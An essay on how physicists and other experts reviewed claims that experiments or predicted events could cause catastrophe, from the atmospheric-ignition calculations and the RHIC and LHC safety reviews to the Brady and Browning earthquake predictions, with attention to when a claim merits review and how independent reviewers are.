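# How scientific communities have judged claims that an experiment could cause a global catastrophe

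## The claims, the machines and the reviews

A *catastrophe claim* is a claim that an activity could kill most or all people or destroy the Earth. Since 1942 physicists have had to judge several such claims about their own work, first about the atomic bomb and later about particle colliders, machines that smash matter together at close to the speed of light. The bomb and the colliders all went ahead. Each time, someone had to decide whether the claim deserved an answer, find people who could give one, and assemble a *safety argument*, the chain of theory, modelling and calculation meant to show that the catastrophe would not happen.

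Ordinary evidence can do little to settle claims that an experiment could cause a global catastrophe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent noted that the proposed mechanisms generally rest on hypothetical phenomena for which no evidence exists, but which do not at first sight contradict the known laws of physics. Physicists therefore often cannot dismiss a claim just by citing a law that forbids the disaster. They also cannot test it by running the experiment, because people fear the experiment itself could cause the disaster.

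### Outsiders and insiders

An *outsider* is someone who makes a catastrophe claim without belonging to the field or institution that runs the activity. In March 1999 Scientific American described the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then nearly finished at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York. By the magazine's own account, worried readers "inundated" it with mail. The July issue carried a letter from one outsider, Walter Wagner, asking whether the machine might make a miniature black hole that would devour the planet. Wagner wrote that his calculations put RHIC below the energy required, but that they might be wrong and the only way to find the threshold was to build a collider and do the experiment. The editors asked the theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. Years later, according to Discover's *World Science Festival*, Wilczek told an audience that Wagner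 had turned out to be "a banana farmer in Hawaii".

The fear that got most of the attention in 1999 came from an expert, Wilczek, who was trying to calm a member of the public. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law-review article on the later dispute at CERN, traces how this happened. In his reply, Wilczek dismissed the black hole. He then added that strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter, were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he called a disaster from them "not plausible". Newspapers seized on the strangelets, and within the month the laboratory's director had called for a committee.

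An *insider* makes a catastrophe claim while working, or after recently working, in the field or institution the claim is about. The clearest case is Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the American atomic bomb. In 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why nuclear bombs can't set the world on fire* (2023), Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues took up the calculation without any prompting from the press, and Teller worked on it with the physicist Emil Konopinski.

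Rainer Plaga was an astrophysicist who had worked at a Max Planck Institute and was a German civil servant by 2008. He had no post at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or in collider physics. In August 2008, weeks before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), he posted *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (Plaga 2008), in which he argued that the laboratory's newest analysis of black holes had left some risk unexamined. He changed the analysis's starting assumptions but did not claim that it contained technical mistakes. He took his model of black holes from peer-reviewed work and borrowed many of the analysis's equations. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, the two physicists who had written the analysis, replied within 19 days.

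Johnson calls Plaga "the polite outsider", which is right about Plaga's position in relation to the machine. But being an outsider in that sense is a poor guide to whether a person can do the physics. Plaga could take the safety argument apart and rebuild it, which most people who write to magazines cannot.

### What a collider does

A collider sends two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions and makes them cross inside large detectors, which record the debris. RHIC collided the nuclei of gold atoms, among other particles. It started in 2000 and was the first collider built for such heavy nuclei. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reviews a quarter-century of its results. RHIC's builders wanted to make a plasma of quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and neutrons, because matter existed in that state in the first microseconds after the Big Bang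 (*Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, Physics Today, 2000).

The LHC is a ring 26.7 kilometres around. Its designers planned to collide protons at 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) each, for a combined energy seven times that of its nearest rival in the United States. For part of the time it collides lead nuclei, with a design energy 28 times that of RHIC.

These energies are tiny in everyday terms. A proton in the LHC carries about as much energy as a mosquito in flight, according to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*. The concentration of the energy matters, not the total. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and their colleagues on Brookhaven's four-physicist committee pointed out that if total energy were the right measure, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. A collider concentrates its energy into a space smaller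 than an atomic nucleus, where it can turn into particles that ordinary matter does not contain.

Physicists build the machine to find such particles, but the search also causes worry because each rise in energy takes them beyond what their instruments have explored. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's own reviewers, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), wrote that one may ask whether collisions are safe "with each increase in accelerator energy". Their answer starts with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike the Earth with more energy than any collider can supply. The *cosmic-ray argument* is that collisions are safe because nature has already produced similar ones in vast numbers without visible harm. The argument depends on how similar the collisions are, and one difference is that a new particle made by a cosmic ray usually flies off at high speed, whereas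 one made in a collider may be slow enough to stay on Earth.

### The four feared events

*Ignition of the atmosphere.* A nuclear explosion heats the air around it so much that nitrogen nuclei might begin to fuse. If the fusion released more energy than the hot air lost, the neighbouring air would ignite, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. A related worry was that hydrogen in the oceans might fuse.

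*Vacuum decay.* Physicists treat empty space as able to exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Our current state may not have the lowest energy. If it doesn't, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower-energy state. That region would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, well beyond the Earth.

A strangelet is a hypothetical piece of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks found in atomic nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the dangerous case, in which a stable, negatively charged strangelet attracts and absorbs one positively charged nucleus after another. It would grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and convert the planet into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

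*Microscopic black holes.* If space has extra dimensions too small for us to have noticed, gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for two colliding protons to form a tiny black hole. Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once. The fear is that one could instead survive, settle inside the Earth and absorb the whole planet.

The fears vary with the machine. Black holes and vacuum decay come up whenever a collider reaches a new energy, as Jaffe and colleagues remarked, but strangelets are a concern specific to collisions of heavy nuclei. Strangelets therefore dominated the debate over RHIC, while black holes dominated the debate over the LHC, which mostly collides protons. The LHC's reviewers also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might break up protons.

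### Bounds and estimates

Reviewers of these claims have given two kinds of number, which readers have often confused. A *risk bound* is an upper limit on a probability, so the true value may be far lower, or zero. A *risk estimate* is a best guess at the probability.

Suppose an office worker has taken the same lift 300 times and it has never fallen. If it fell once in every 100 rides on average, the chance of 300 safe rides in a row would be only about one in twenty. She can therefore say, with roughly 95% confidence, that the risk per ride is below 1 in 100. This figure is an upper bound, and she reached it without knowing anything about lifts. An engineer who has inspected the cables and brakes might estimate the risk at one in many millions, which is consistent with her bound. Anyone who mistook the bound for an estimate would think the lift far more dangerous than the engineer does.

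Bounds appeal to reviewers because they require little theory. Nobody knows how a strangelet would behave, so an estimate of the danger from one would rest on guesswork, while a bound needs mainly a long record of collisions in which nothing went wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that "rather than making a risk estimate", they would use deliberately weak constraints and so overestimate the danger. They showed that the survival of the Moon, taken alone, limits the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years to only about one in a thousand. None of the three believed the chance was anywhere near that high, and they went on to look for evidence that would support a tighter bound.

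A bound also has a weakness, because a record of safe trials limits the risk only of similar trials. If the worker always rode the lift alone, her 300 trips are weak evidence about its safety with twelve people in it. A critic can therefore challenge a bound without disputing the arithmetic.

### The reviews from 1942 to 2008

The table lists the main reviews by date. The first row covers several years because the wartime calculations came before the report that writers now usually cite. That report dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces its summary. The astrophysicist Piet Hut gives a first-hand account of the second row in *Vacuum Stability*, explaining that he and Martin Rees wondered whether future accelerators might create conditions that had never occurred naturally on Earth. The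 last row comes from the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* by the CERN Scientific Policy Committee, which advises CERN's governing council on science.

| Date | Claim | Who raised it | Who reviewed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–46 | A nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere | Edward Teller, an insider | Teller, Emil Konopinski and colleagues in the bomb project | No self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started" (Inside Science) |
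| 1983 | An accelerator could trigger vacuum decay | Piet Hut and Martin Rees, as a question of their own | Hut and Rees | "No need to worry" (Hut) |
| 1999 | RHIC could produce black holes, vacuum decay or strangelets | Walter Wagner, an outsider, on black holes; Frank Wilczek mentioned strangelets in reply | Brookhaven's committee of four physicists, Wilczek among them | "Firmly excluded"; no reason to delay the machine (Jaffe and colleagues) |
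| 1999 | RHIC could produce dangerous strangelets | The same exchange of letters | Three physicists based at CERN | No danger, "beyond reasonable doubt" (Dar and colleagues) |
| 2003 | The LHC could produce black holes, strangelets, monopoles or vacuum decay | CERN's management, expecting questions like those about RHIC | LHC Safety Study Group | No basis for "any conceivable threat" (Ellis and colleagues) |
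| 2008 | The same four, with most attention to black holes and strangelets | Renewed public concern as the start-up approached | LHC Safety Assessment Group, five physicists | Black holes "present no conceivable danger"; nor do strangelets (Ellis and colleagues) |
| 2008 | The same four | The president of CERN's council, who wanted a second opinion | CERN Scientific Policy Committee, through a panel of five | "No basis for any concerns" (CERN Scientific Policy Committee) |

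These reviews were of different kinds. Teller and his colleagues studied the atmosphere from inside the bomb project. Hut and Rees, and later Dar and colleagues, published ordinary research papers. Brookhaven commissioned its committee's review of RHIC, and CERN commissioned the three reviews of the LHC. Each laboratory was preparing to run the machine under review. Plaga has no row in the table because he published after the 2008 reviewers had finished, and only Giddings and Mangano replied to him, writing under their own names.

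No reviewer ever found a claim sound, but the wording of the verdicts changed, from "not likely" in 1946 to "no conceivable danger" in 2008. Some of that change may be due to better evidence and some to readership, since the 1946 report went to other weapons scientists and the later reviewers knew that journalists were waiting. The reasons behind the verdicts also changed. Johnson points out that the 2003 group relied on black holes evaporating, while the 2008 group relied mostly on evidence from stars.

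In 2009, Johnson expected courts to hear more doomsday cases and listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the likely sources. Developers and governments now face catastrophe claims about AI both from people who build the systems, as with Teller, and from people who have never worked on one, as with Wagner. AI also has no single start-up date by which a committee could be asked to finish its review.

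## Deciding whether a claim deserves a formal review

An institution that receives a catastrophe claim can ignore it, answer it informally, or convene a panel. An informal answer, such as a letter to a magazine or a statement from the press office, may take an afternoon. A panel takes experts away from other work for days or months, and scientists often worry that convening one makes a weak claim look strong. In 1999 RHIC's critics first got an informal answer, and the laboratory's director commissioned a panel within weeks.

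### Brookhaven, summer 1999

The July issue of Scientific American printed Wagner's question about black holes and a vaguer one from a Canadian reader, Michael Cogill, who asked whether physicists might "somehow alter the underlying nature of things". Frank Wilczek answered both. He wrote that scientists must take such possibilities seriously even when the risk seems remote, and he recalled the wartime physicists who had checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought RHIC was safe because of the cosmic-ray argument and because earlier experiments had given physicists good reason to trust their theories in this range.

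His lines on strangelets caused the trouble. He compared the danger to "ice-9", the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, then assured readers that strangelets "are not aggressive" and would "start out very, very small". In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) doubted that this comforted any worried layperson.

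On 18 July the Sunday Times of London reported that RHIC might destroy the Earth (reprinted in Brindejonc and van Hees, 2000, *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*). It quoted John Nelson, who led the British team at RHIC, as calling any risk "astonishingly unlikely" and adding, "but I could not prove it". When Kapusta retold this in a talk in 2005, Nelson objected from the audience that the paper had misquoted him. Robert Jaffe, a strangelet theorist, told the Sunday Times that the chance of "something unusual happening is not zero". Within days he told Newsday that the idea of a strangelet catastrophe was "preposterous". The two remarks are compatible, but most newspaper readers would probably not have seen how. By then a reporter had phoned Brookhaven to ask whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane.

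The exchange of letters probably prompted the review, and the newspapers made it urgent. The Sunday Times reported that the director, John Marburger, had set up a committee the week before, and Marburger told Newsday that he had decided "several weeks ago" to ask leading physicists for a white paper. These dates suggest that plans for the review came before the newspaper coverage, not after it as Wong tells it in *The Safety of Strangelets*. Held (1999), who worked on one of RHIC's experiments, forwarded most of these documents to a mailing list during the argument, in *Re: Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*.

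Held's message also contains the sharpest criticism of how Marburger announced the review. On 19 July Marburger stated that there was "no chance" of a disaster, then said three paragraphs later that he had asked experts for a comprehensive report on the safety arguments. Michael Parks, a father of two young children, wrote to the laboratory to ask why anyone needed a report if there was no chance. The press office replied that scientists were "quite sure it could never happen", which did not answer his question. Parks had a point. Marburger had asked the physicists to gather existing arguments into one document, which was worth doing but is different from testing whether those arguments hold.

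The review did not delay the collider. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced the finished report on 6 October, some months before the first high-energy collisions.

### The Bevalac, 1974 to 1979

Physicists at Berkeley had faced much the same worry two decades earlier and handled it almost in private. The Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, fired atomic nuclei at fixed targets to compress nuclear matter. In 1974 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that compressed nuclei might turn into a denser, possibly more stable kind of matter. At a conference that year someone asked, "what if it could also grow?" The participants discussed the question briefly without reaching a conclusion, and the Bevalac began running with light nuclei such as carbon and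 oxygen.

The question came up again in November 1977, when a visiting physicist mentioned it at a Berkeley symposium. Bernard Harvey, who directed the laboratory's nuclear science, thought it deserved serious consideration and recruited a committee of seven, including himself and Lee. The committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not make the dangerous matter. Such matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and carry no charge, since a positive charge would repel the nuclei it would have to absorb. The committee added that cosmic rays of similar energy had struck the Moon for billions of years without any such result.

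The written record is thin. Kapusta reproduces the committee's position paper, a single page dated May 1979 with no calculations. It never circulated widely. The laboratory director's office could not find a copy when he asked for one, so he got it from a colleague. Brindejonc and van Hees write that Wagner tried to stop the Bevalac in the 1980s, but give no details.

The quiet approach avoided a scare at the time, and the laboratory went on to accelerate uranium nuclei in 1981–82. But it caused problems later. In 1993 two physicists mentioned in Physics Today that "meetings were held behind closed doors" about whether to abandon the experiments. The FBI was then hunting the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to scientists and engineers, and it put both physicists on its watch list as possible targets. In 1999 Brookhaven had no published Berkeley review to cite.

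### Two earthquake predictions

Two American earthquake predictions show what can happen when experts respond late to a false alarm. They differ from catastrophe claims because no experiment would have caused the earthquakes and most of humanity would have survived them. They are still useful examples because each prediction gave a date, after which everyone knew whether it was right. In both cases, the experts belonged to the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a standing panel that advises the director of the US Geological Survey (USGS).

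Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts in deep mines and came to believe that earthquakes develop in the same way. By June 1978 he was predicting a shock of about magnitude 9.2 off Peru in late 1981. William Spence of the US Geological Survey (USGS) supported him. Hough (2010), in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, recounts that leading USGS scientists were already unconvinced at a meeting in May 1979, because Brady had published no full account of his theory, but they did not announce their doubts. Later that year the prediction reached the Peruvian public, and in early 1980 Peru's newspapers learned that the country's Red Cross had asked the United States for supplies including 100,000 body bags. Rob Wesson, a senior USGS official, wrote that spring that none of the doubters had publicly challenged Brady, because no scientist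 wanted to promise Peru several years without a big earthquake.

NEPEC heard Brady in January 1981, twenty months after the USGS meeting, and concluded that he had shown it nothing "that lends substance to the predicted times, locations, and magnitudes". In March, The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* said in its headline that Peru could now relax, but Peruvians did not. John Filson, a USGS official and council member, flew to Lima in June, three days before the date Brady had by then set for a first great shock. Property prices had fallen, and bookings at Filson's hotel were down to about a third of normal. The day passed without an earthquake, and Brady withdrew his prediction in July.

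Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave even odds of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990, when the pull of the Moon and Sun on the Earth's crust would peak. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993), whose lead author had once backed Brady, gives the chronology. On 18 May 1990 a consortium of state emergency agencies asked NEPEC to evaluate the prediction. NEPEC declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant, as it had most of the roughly 300 it had received since 1977.

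In July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch ran the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously" over an article quoting David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre in Missouri. By mid-September one county emergency office was taking more than 100 calls a day. On 20 September the USGS asked NEPEC for a full evaluation. A working group wrote it in under two weeks, and the agencies released it on 18 October, five months after the first request.

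Schools went on announcing closures after the rebuttal, and up to 40,000 pupils in Missouri missed school on 3 December. Homeowners in the state spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their insurance. No earthquake came. Spence and colleagues judged the rebuttal "too late and generally too little publicized to have much effect".

Delay in answering the earthquake predictions for the Memphis region and Peru probably did harm, but nobody has measured how much an earlier answer would have prevented. Spence and colleagues' best evidence that a rebuttal helped is that people seemed calmer around Memphis, where Memphis State University had included one with the safety leaflets it sent out. They admit that this impression is subjective, and one of them worked at the university. Some of the insurance may also have been sensible, since the region had three great earthquakes in 1811–12.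 In *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, Olson and Olson (2001) found widespread anxiety in Peru but a "relatively modest" change in behaviour. Filson described a stronger reaction, but he based his account on a single tense weekend in Lima.

### Tests for triage

None of these institutions used a written checklist, but the cases suggest five questions that a few competent people could ask before anyone convenes a panel.

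Asking whether the claimant states a mechanism screens out few claims, but it gives reviewers something to check. Wagner stated one for his black hole, as did Browning and the physicists who worried about strangelets and about the Bevalac. Cogill did not. Brady is harder to classify, because he presented a great deal of mathematics that his audience could not follow. On the first day of the hearing the chairman stopped him because "no one is understanding what is going on", and a local newspaper then portrayed him as a misunderstood genius. The council spent the second day pressing him for equations.

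One test is whether the proposed mechanism fits tested physics. Wagner's black hole failed it. Jaffe told Newsday that RHIC's energies were about a hundred thousand trillion times too low for gravity to matter between particles, and a scientist can explain that in a letter. The claims about strangelets and Lee and Wick's dense matter needed proper work, because nobody could calculate whether strange matter was stable, and in the mid-1970s nobody could rule out the dense matter. Browning's claim did not need such work, because the tides he relied on change the stress in the crust by about 0.3 millibars, less than a change in the weather often does. Brady's published theory contained an error that another seismologist had already pointed out in a draft paper.

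A claim can be checked against what people should already have seen if it were true. Tides about as strong as those behind Browning's earthquake prediction had occurred in 1964 and 1982, with no significant earthquake on either date. Brady eventually produced an equation in which larger earthquakes had longer warning periods, but he had found a warning period of about eight years before a 1971 California earthquake and expected a far larger one in Peru after only seven. If accelerators could make a strangelet that would destroy the Earth, cosmic rays striking the Moon should have destroyed it long ago. This check is incomplete because a strangelet made on the Moon might break up before it could grow, but the Moon's survival is still a reason for calm while a review goes on.

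It matters whether the activity can be postponed. RHIC's start could have been delayed, although its reviewers finished in time. The Bevalac had been running with light nuclei for about three years before Harvey's committee met. Kapusta infers that physicists worried mainly about heavy nuclei, which came later, but if the claim deserved a committee at all, the sensible time was before the first beam. An earthquake cannot be postponed. The claimant's predicted date sets the deadline, and each week without an answer leaves less time for one to help.

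The last consideration is whether the stakes justify the time a review would take. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire does not. Multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by the number of people it would kill gives 1,000 *expected deaths*. A day and a half of seven people's time is trivial by comparison.

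The greater drawback may be the attention a review attracts. Many seismologists kept quiet in 1990 because they did not want to dignify Browning's prediction, and Parks took Marburger's review as a sign that the laboratory could not rule out disaster. Worrying about publicity is reasonable while a claim is obscure, and NEPEC could not have held a hearing on all 300 predictions. Once newspapers are printing the claim every week, scientists also make it seem more credible by staying silent.

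NEPEC mistakenly treated whether to investigate a claim and whether to respond to it publicly as a single decision. Browning's prediction hardly needed investigating, but by midsummer it badly needed a public answer. Harvey's committee made a different mistake by investigating a serious question and then telling almost nobody the result.

### The pencil objection

Ord and colleagues argue that any safety argument might contain a mistake, so no calculation can show that a risk is zero. They faced the objection that people would then have to stop dropping pencils, since nobody can prove that dropping one will not end the world. Similarly, if formal reviews take little effort and everyone's life is at stake, it can seem that every claim deserves one, however silly.

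One argument for ignoring the risk of dropping a pencil is that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses cancel, and the person holding the pencil can ignore both. This argument doesn't work for strangelets, because physicists could describe how running RHIC might lead to disaster, however unlikely, and nobody had described how leaving it switched off might do so.

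The reply depends largely on the word "plausible", which Ord and colleagues do not define. Anyone can quickly invent a mechanism by which dropping a pencil causes a catastrophe, and that claim would pass the first of the five questions. It has to be rejected on the questions about tested physics and past evidence, and it easily fails those because people have been dropping pencils for centuries. RHIC had no such record in 1999, so its defenders had to rely on the record of cosmic-ray collisions instead.

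## Choosing reviewers and securing their independence

The physicists who best understand a collider are usually the ones who most want to use it, so a laboratory that convenes a review has to weigh its reviewers' expertise against their stake in the experiment.

CERN called some of the LHC's reviewers "independent", a word that can mean at least four things. Reviewers are independent in employment if the laboratory under review does not pay their salaries. They are independent in career interest if their own research gains nothing from the machine. A university professor who helped build one of its detectors is independent in the first sense but not the second. A panel is independent in discipline if some of its members come from outside the field, for instance from risk analysis, and may question habits that physicists share. A later panel is independent of the first panel's reasoning if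 its members work through the problem themselves instead of checking the earlier report for mistakes.

Adding reviews helps little if the reviewers share a blind spot. In 2007 an LHC magnet unit exploded during a test because of a design fault. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the magnet, admitted that engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces" in the design and in four separate reviews (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*).

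### Brookhaven's four professors

John Marburger chose four physicists to write up the safety arguments for RHIC: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. None of them worked for Brookhaven, but the two experimentalists, Busza and Sandweiss, had ties to RHIC. Busza led PHOBOS, one of the collider's four original experiments, and Sandweiss's name is on the papers of another, STAR. Sandweiss had also led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator. That search found none, which the committee cited as evidence of safety.

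The two theorists had less directly at stake. Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strange matter in the 1980s. Wilczek had shared in the discovery that led physicists to predict the plasma RHIC's builders hoped to make, and he had brought strangelets into the argument with his letter to Scientific American.

Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risk in 2004, complained that all four reviewers had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. Kapusta defended them on the grounds that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations and that, as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together before the report. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the four would defer to one another, but it does not address Posner's worry that they all wanted the same result.

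Other physicists and one outsider checked the committee's work. Soon after the first version came out in October 1999, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz found a gap in its argument from the survival of the Moon, and Adrian Kent objected to how it described its risk bounds. The committee issued a substantially revised version in May 2000. In a note among the references, it thanked Kent and Walter Wagner, the outsider who had asked about black holes, for correspondence about a further loophole. Calogero (2001) observed in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* that the text never referred to this note.

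The correction came too late to affect the decision. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent wrote that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain authorisation again or to tell the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

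### CERN's reviewers, 1999 to 2008

Nobody appointed Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz to review the risk. They wrote their paper in CERN's theory division, where Dar was visiting from the Technion in Israel. They had no stake in RHIC, but CERN was planning its own heavy-nuclei collisions in an LHC experiment called ALICE. In a sign of candour, they also applied their method to ALICE, found the resulting bounds inadequate and suggested further investigation, as Kent notes.

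The checks on their paper before publication were light. Nature rejected it as not interesting enough for its readers. Physics Letters B then accepted it one day after receiving it, according to Calogero. Nature did publish a comment on the affair by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson. They repeated both groups' reassurances without mentioning that one group had undermined the other's argument about the Moon.

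According to Cartlidge's *Law and the end of the world* (2010), CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up the LHC Safety Study Group to head off a scare like the one over RHIC. The group's report, published by CERN in 2003, has six authors. Jean-Paul Blaizot of Saclay, John Iliopoulos of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Jes Madsen of Aarhus and Graham Ross of Oxford were theorists, and Madsen was an authority on strangelets. Peter Sonderegger of CERN and Hans Specht of Heidelberg had worked on earlier heavy-ion experiments at CERN. Judged by its members' employers, this was the most independent panel that CERN itself convened to write a safety report.

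In 2007 CERN's management formed the LHC Safety Assessment Group to update the 2003 report. Its members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. CERN told the public that they were not involved in the LHC experiments. But Johnson points out that the first version of their report listed all five as members of CERN's theory division. CERN never presented the group as independent. A revised version of the report dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation. He also belonged to the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, which probably explains why Cartlidge counts one member from outside CERN.

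For black holes, the group relied on a long technical paper that Mangano had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, so Mangano was helping to assess his own work. Giddings held no post at CERN while writing it, but CERN had approved his application for a visiting position in 2006, and he took up the position later and held it in 2009. Like Wilczek, Giddings had also helped to raise the question he later helped to answer, having co-written one of the papers suggesting that the LHC might make black holes.

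The president of CERN's Council then asked the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 scientists from outside CERN, for an "independent opinion". The committee gave the task to Peter Braun-Munzinger of the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza of Barcelona, the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft of Utrecht, Bryan Webber of Cambridge and Fabio Zwirner of Padua. 't Hooft, Webber and Zwirner were theorists. Braun-Munzinger and Cavalli-Sforza were members of LHC experiments, and their names are on the papers of ALICE and ATLAS respectively. In a press release on the eve of the first beam, CERN (2008) described the five as "independent scientists". None of them worked for CERN, but Braun-Munzinger and Cavalli-Sforza were waiting for data from the LHC.

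The CERN Scientific Policy Committee gave its panel two documents to examine, the assessment group's report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The panel's four-page opinion summarises both and endorses them fully, but contains no new calculations. Johnson noticed that the wording became more confident at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance", the assessment group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee called the supporting data "irrefutable". The extra confidence might have been justified if the panel had tested the argument itself.

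| Review | Employment | Career interest | Discipline | Earlier panel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven committee, 1999 | Independent | Two of four had ties to RHIC experiments | All physicists | First review of RHIC |
| Dar and colleagues, 1999 | Independent of Brookhaven | CERN planned similar collisions | All physicists | Independent; found a gap in Brookhaven's argument |
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | Five of six from outside CERN | Two had worked on earlier CERN experiments | All physicists | Partly; kept the 1999 arguments on strangelets, added work on black holes |
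| LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | At most one from outside CERN | The LHC was their laboratory's main project | All physicists | Partly; replaced the main argument on black holes |
| Scientific Policy Committee panel, 2008 | Independent | Two of five belonged to LHC experiments | All physicists | Not independent; examined the assessment group's documents |

No panel was independent of the discipline whose experiment it reviewed. The Bevalac committee of 1978 came a little closer, because its seven members included Kinsey Anderson, the director of Berkeley's space sciences laboratory. But it was less independent in another way, because Harvey chose the members, sat with them and received their report.

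### Whether disinterested experts exist

Kent objected that a facility's managers choose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists then use their personal standards to decide how much risk the rest of the world will bear. He wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to be involved in the debate well before the experiment began. Calogero also argued that once a laboratory has spent most of the money for an experiment, as Brookhaven had on RHIC by 1999, cancelling becomes so wasteful that nobody will want to do it, even for good reasons.

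Johnson doubts that enough such experts exist. CERN boasts that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and Johnson thinks the other half are largely their friends and acquaintances. The record supports his concern. Kapusta had recently joined an LHC experiment when he defended the Brookhaven committee, and even Kent's critical paper has a CERN preprint number as well as a Cambridge one.

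Defenders of the panels reply that only specialists can check the physics. This is true of the central calculations, since few people outside the field could have followed Giddings and Mangano's paper. But non-specialists can still find gaps in a safety argument. Kent works on quantum theory and Wagner did not belong to the field at all, yet their correspondence led the Brookhaven committee to admit a loophole.

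Some of the mistakes also had little to do with nuclear physics. The first version of the committee's report described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. A risk analyst with no knowledge of strangelets could have caught this mistake quickly. This seems a good reason to put one or two risk analysts on the panel and leave the calculations to the physicists.

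Reviewers would also die in any catastrophe they overlooked, which makes deliberate concealment very unlikely. This protects much less against wishful thinking, because a reviewer who sincerely believes the machine is safe feels no danger. Social penalties also favor declaring a machine safe, since a physicist who raises a false alarm has to face colleagues afterwards, while one who misses a real catastrophe would not survive to face them. Kapusta recalls a similar joke about the Bevalac, that if it had consumed the Earth, no physicist would have been around to take the blame.

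In answer to Johnson, CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the policy committee consisted of scientists from outside CERN and that the 2008 report had been peer reviewed. Journal referees catch errors, but editors generally choose them from the same field as the authors and ask them whether a paper deserves publication, not whether a machine should run. The timing also limits this defence, because the assessment group's report appeared in a journal on 5 September 2008, more than two months after the Council had received it and days before the first beam. In the RHIC case, posting the report publicly provided the more useful check, because it allowed scrutiny by people whom no editor would have thought to ask.

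### Whether the reviewers already knew the answer

Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, had been secretary-general of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists best known for its work on nuclear weapons. He was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts who unanimously called it safe, but the way they talked about it disturbed him. Many of the colleagues he consulted, some of them friends, seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about getting the facts exactly right. Some dismissed the matter with jokes. The same people insisted that biologists working on genes needed outside oversight, because they considered the dangers in that field real.

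Calogero thought the safety papers showed traces of this attitude, though he did not question their authors' good faith. He thought it mattered because scientists who mute a debate to avoid alarming people are more likely to make a silly mistake, and because the public, if it notices, will stop believing scientists on questions that only they can answer competently. For the private conversations, he offered only his own impression and named nobody. The evidence on the papers is firmer, since the Brookhaven committee removed several of its most reassuring sentences after criticism.

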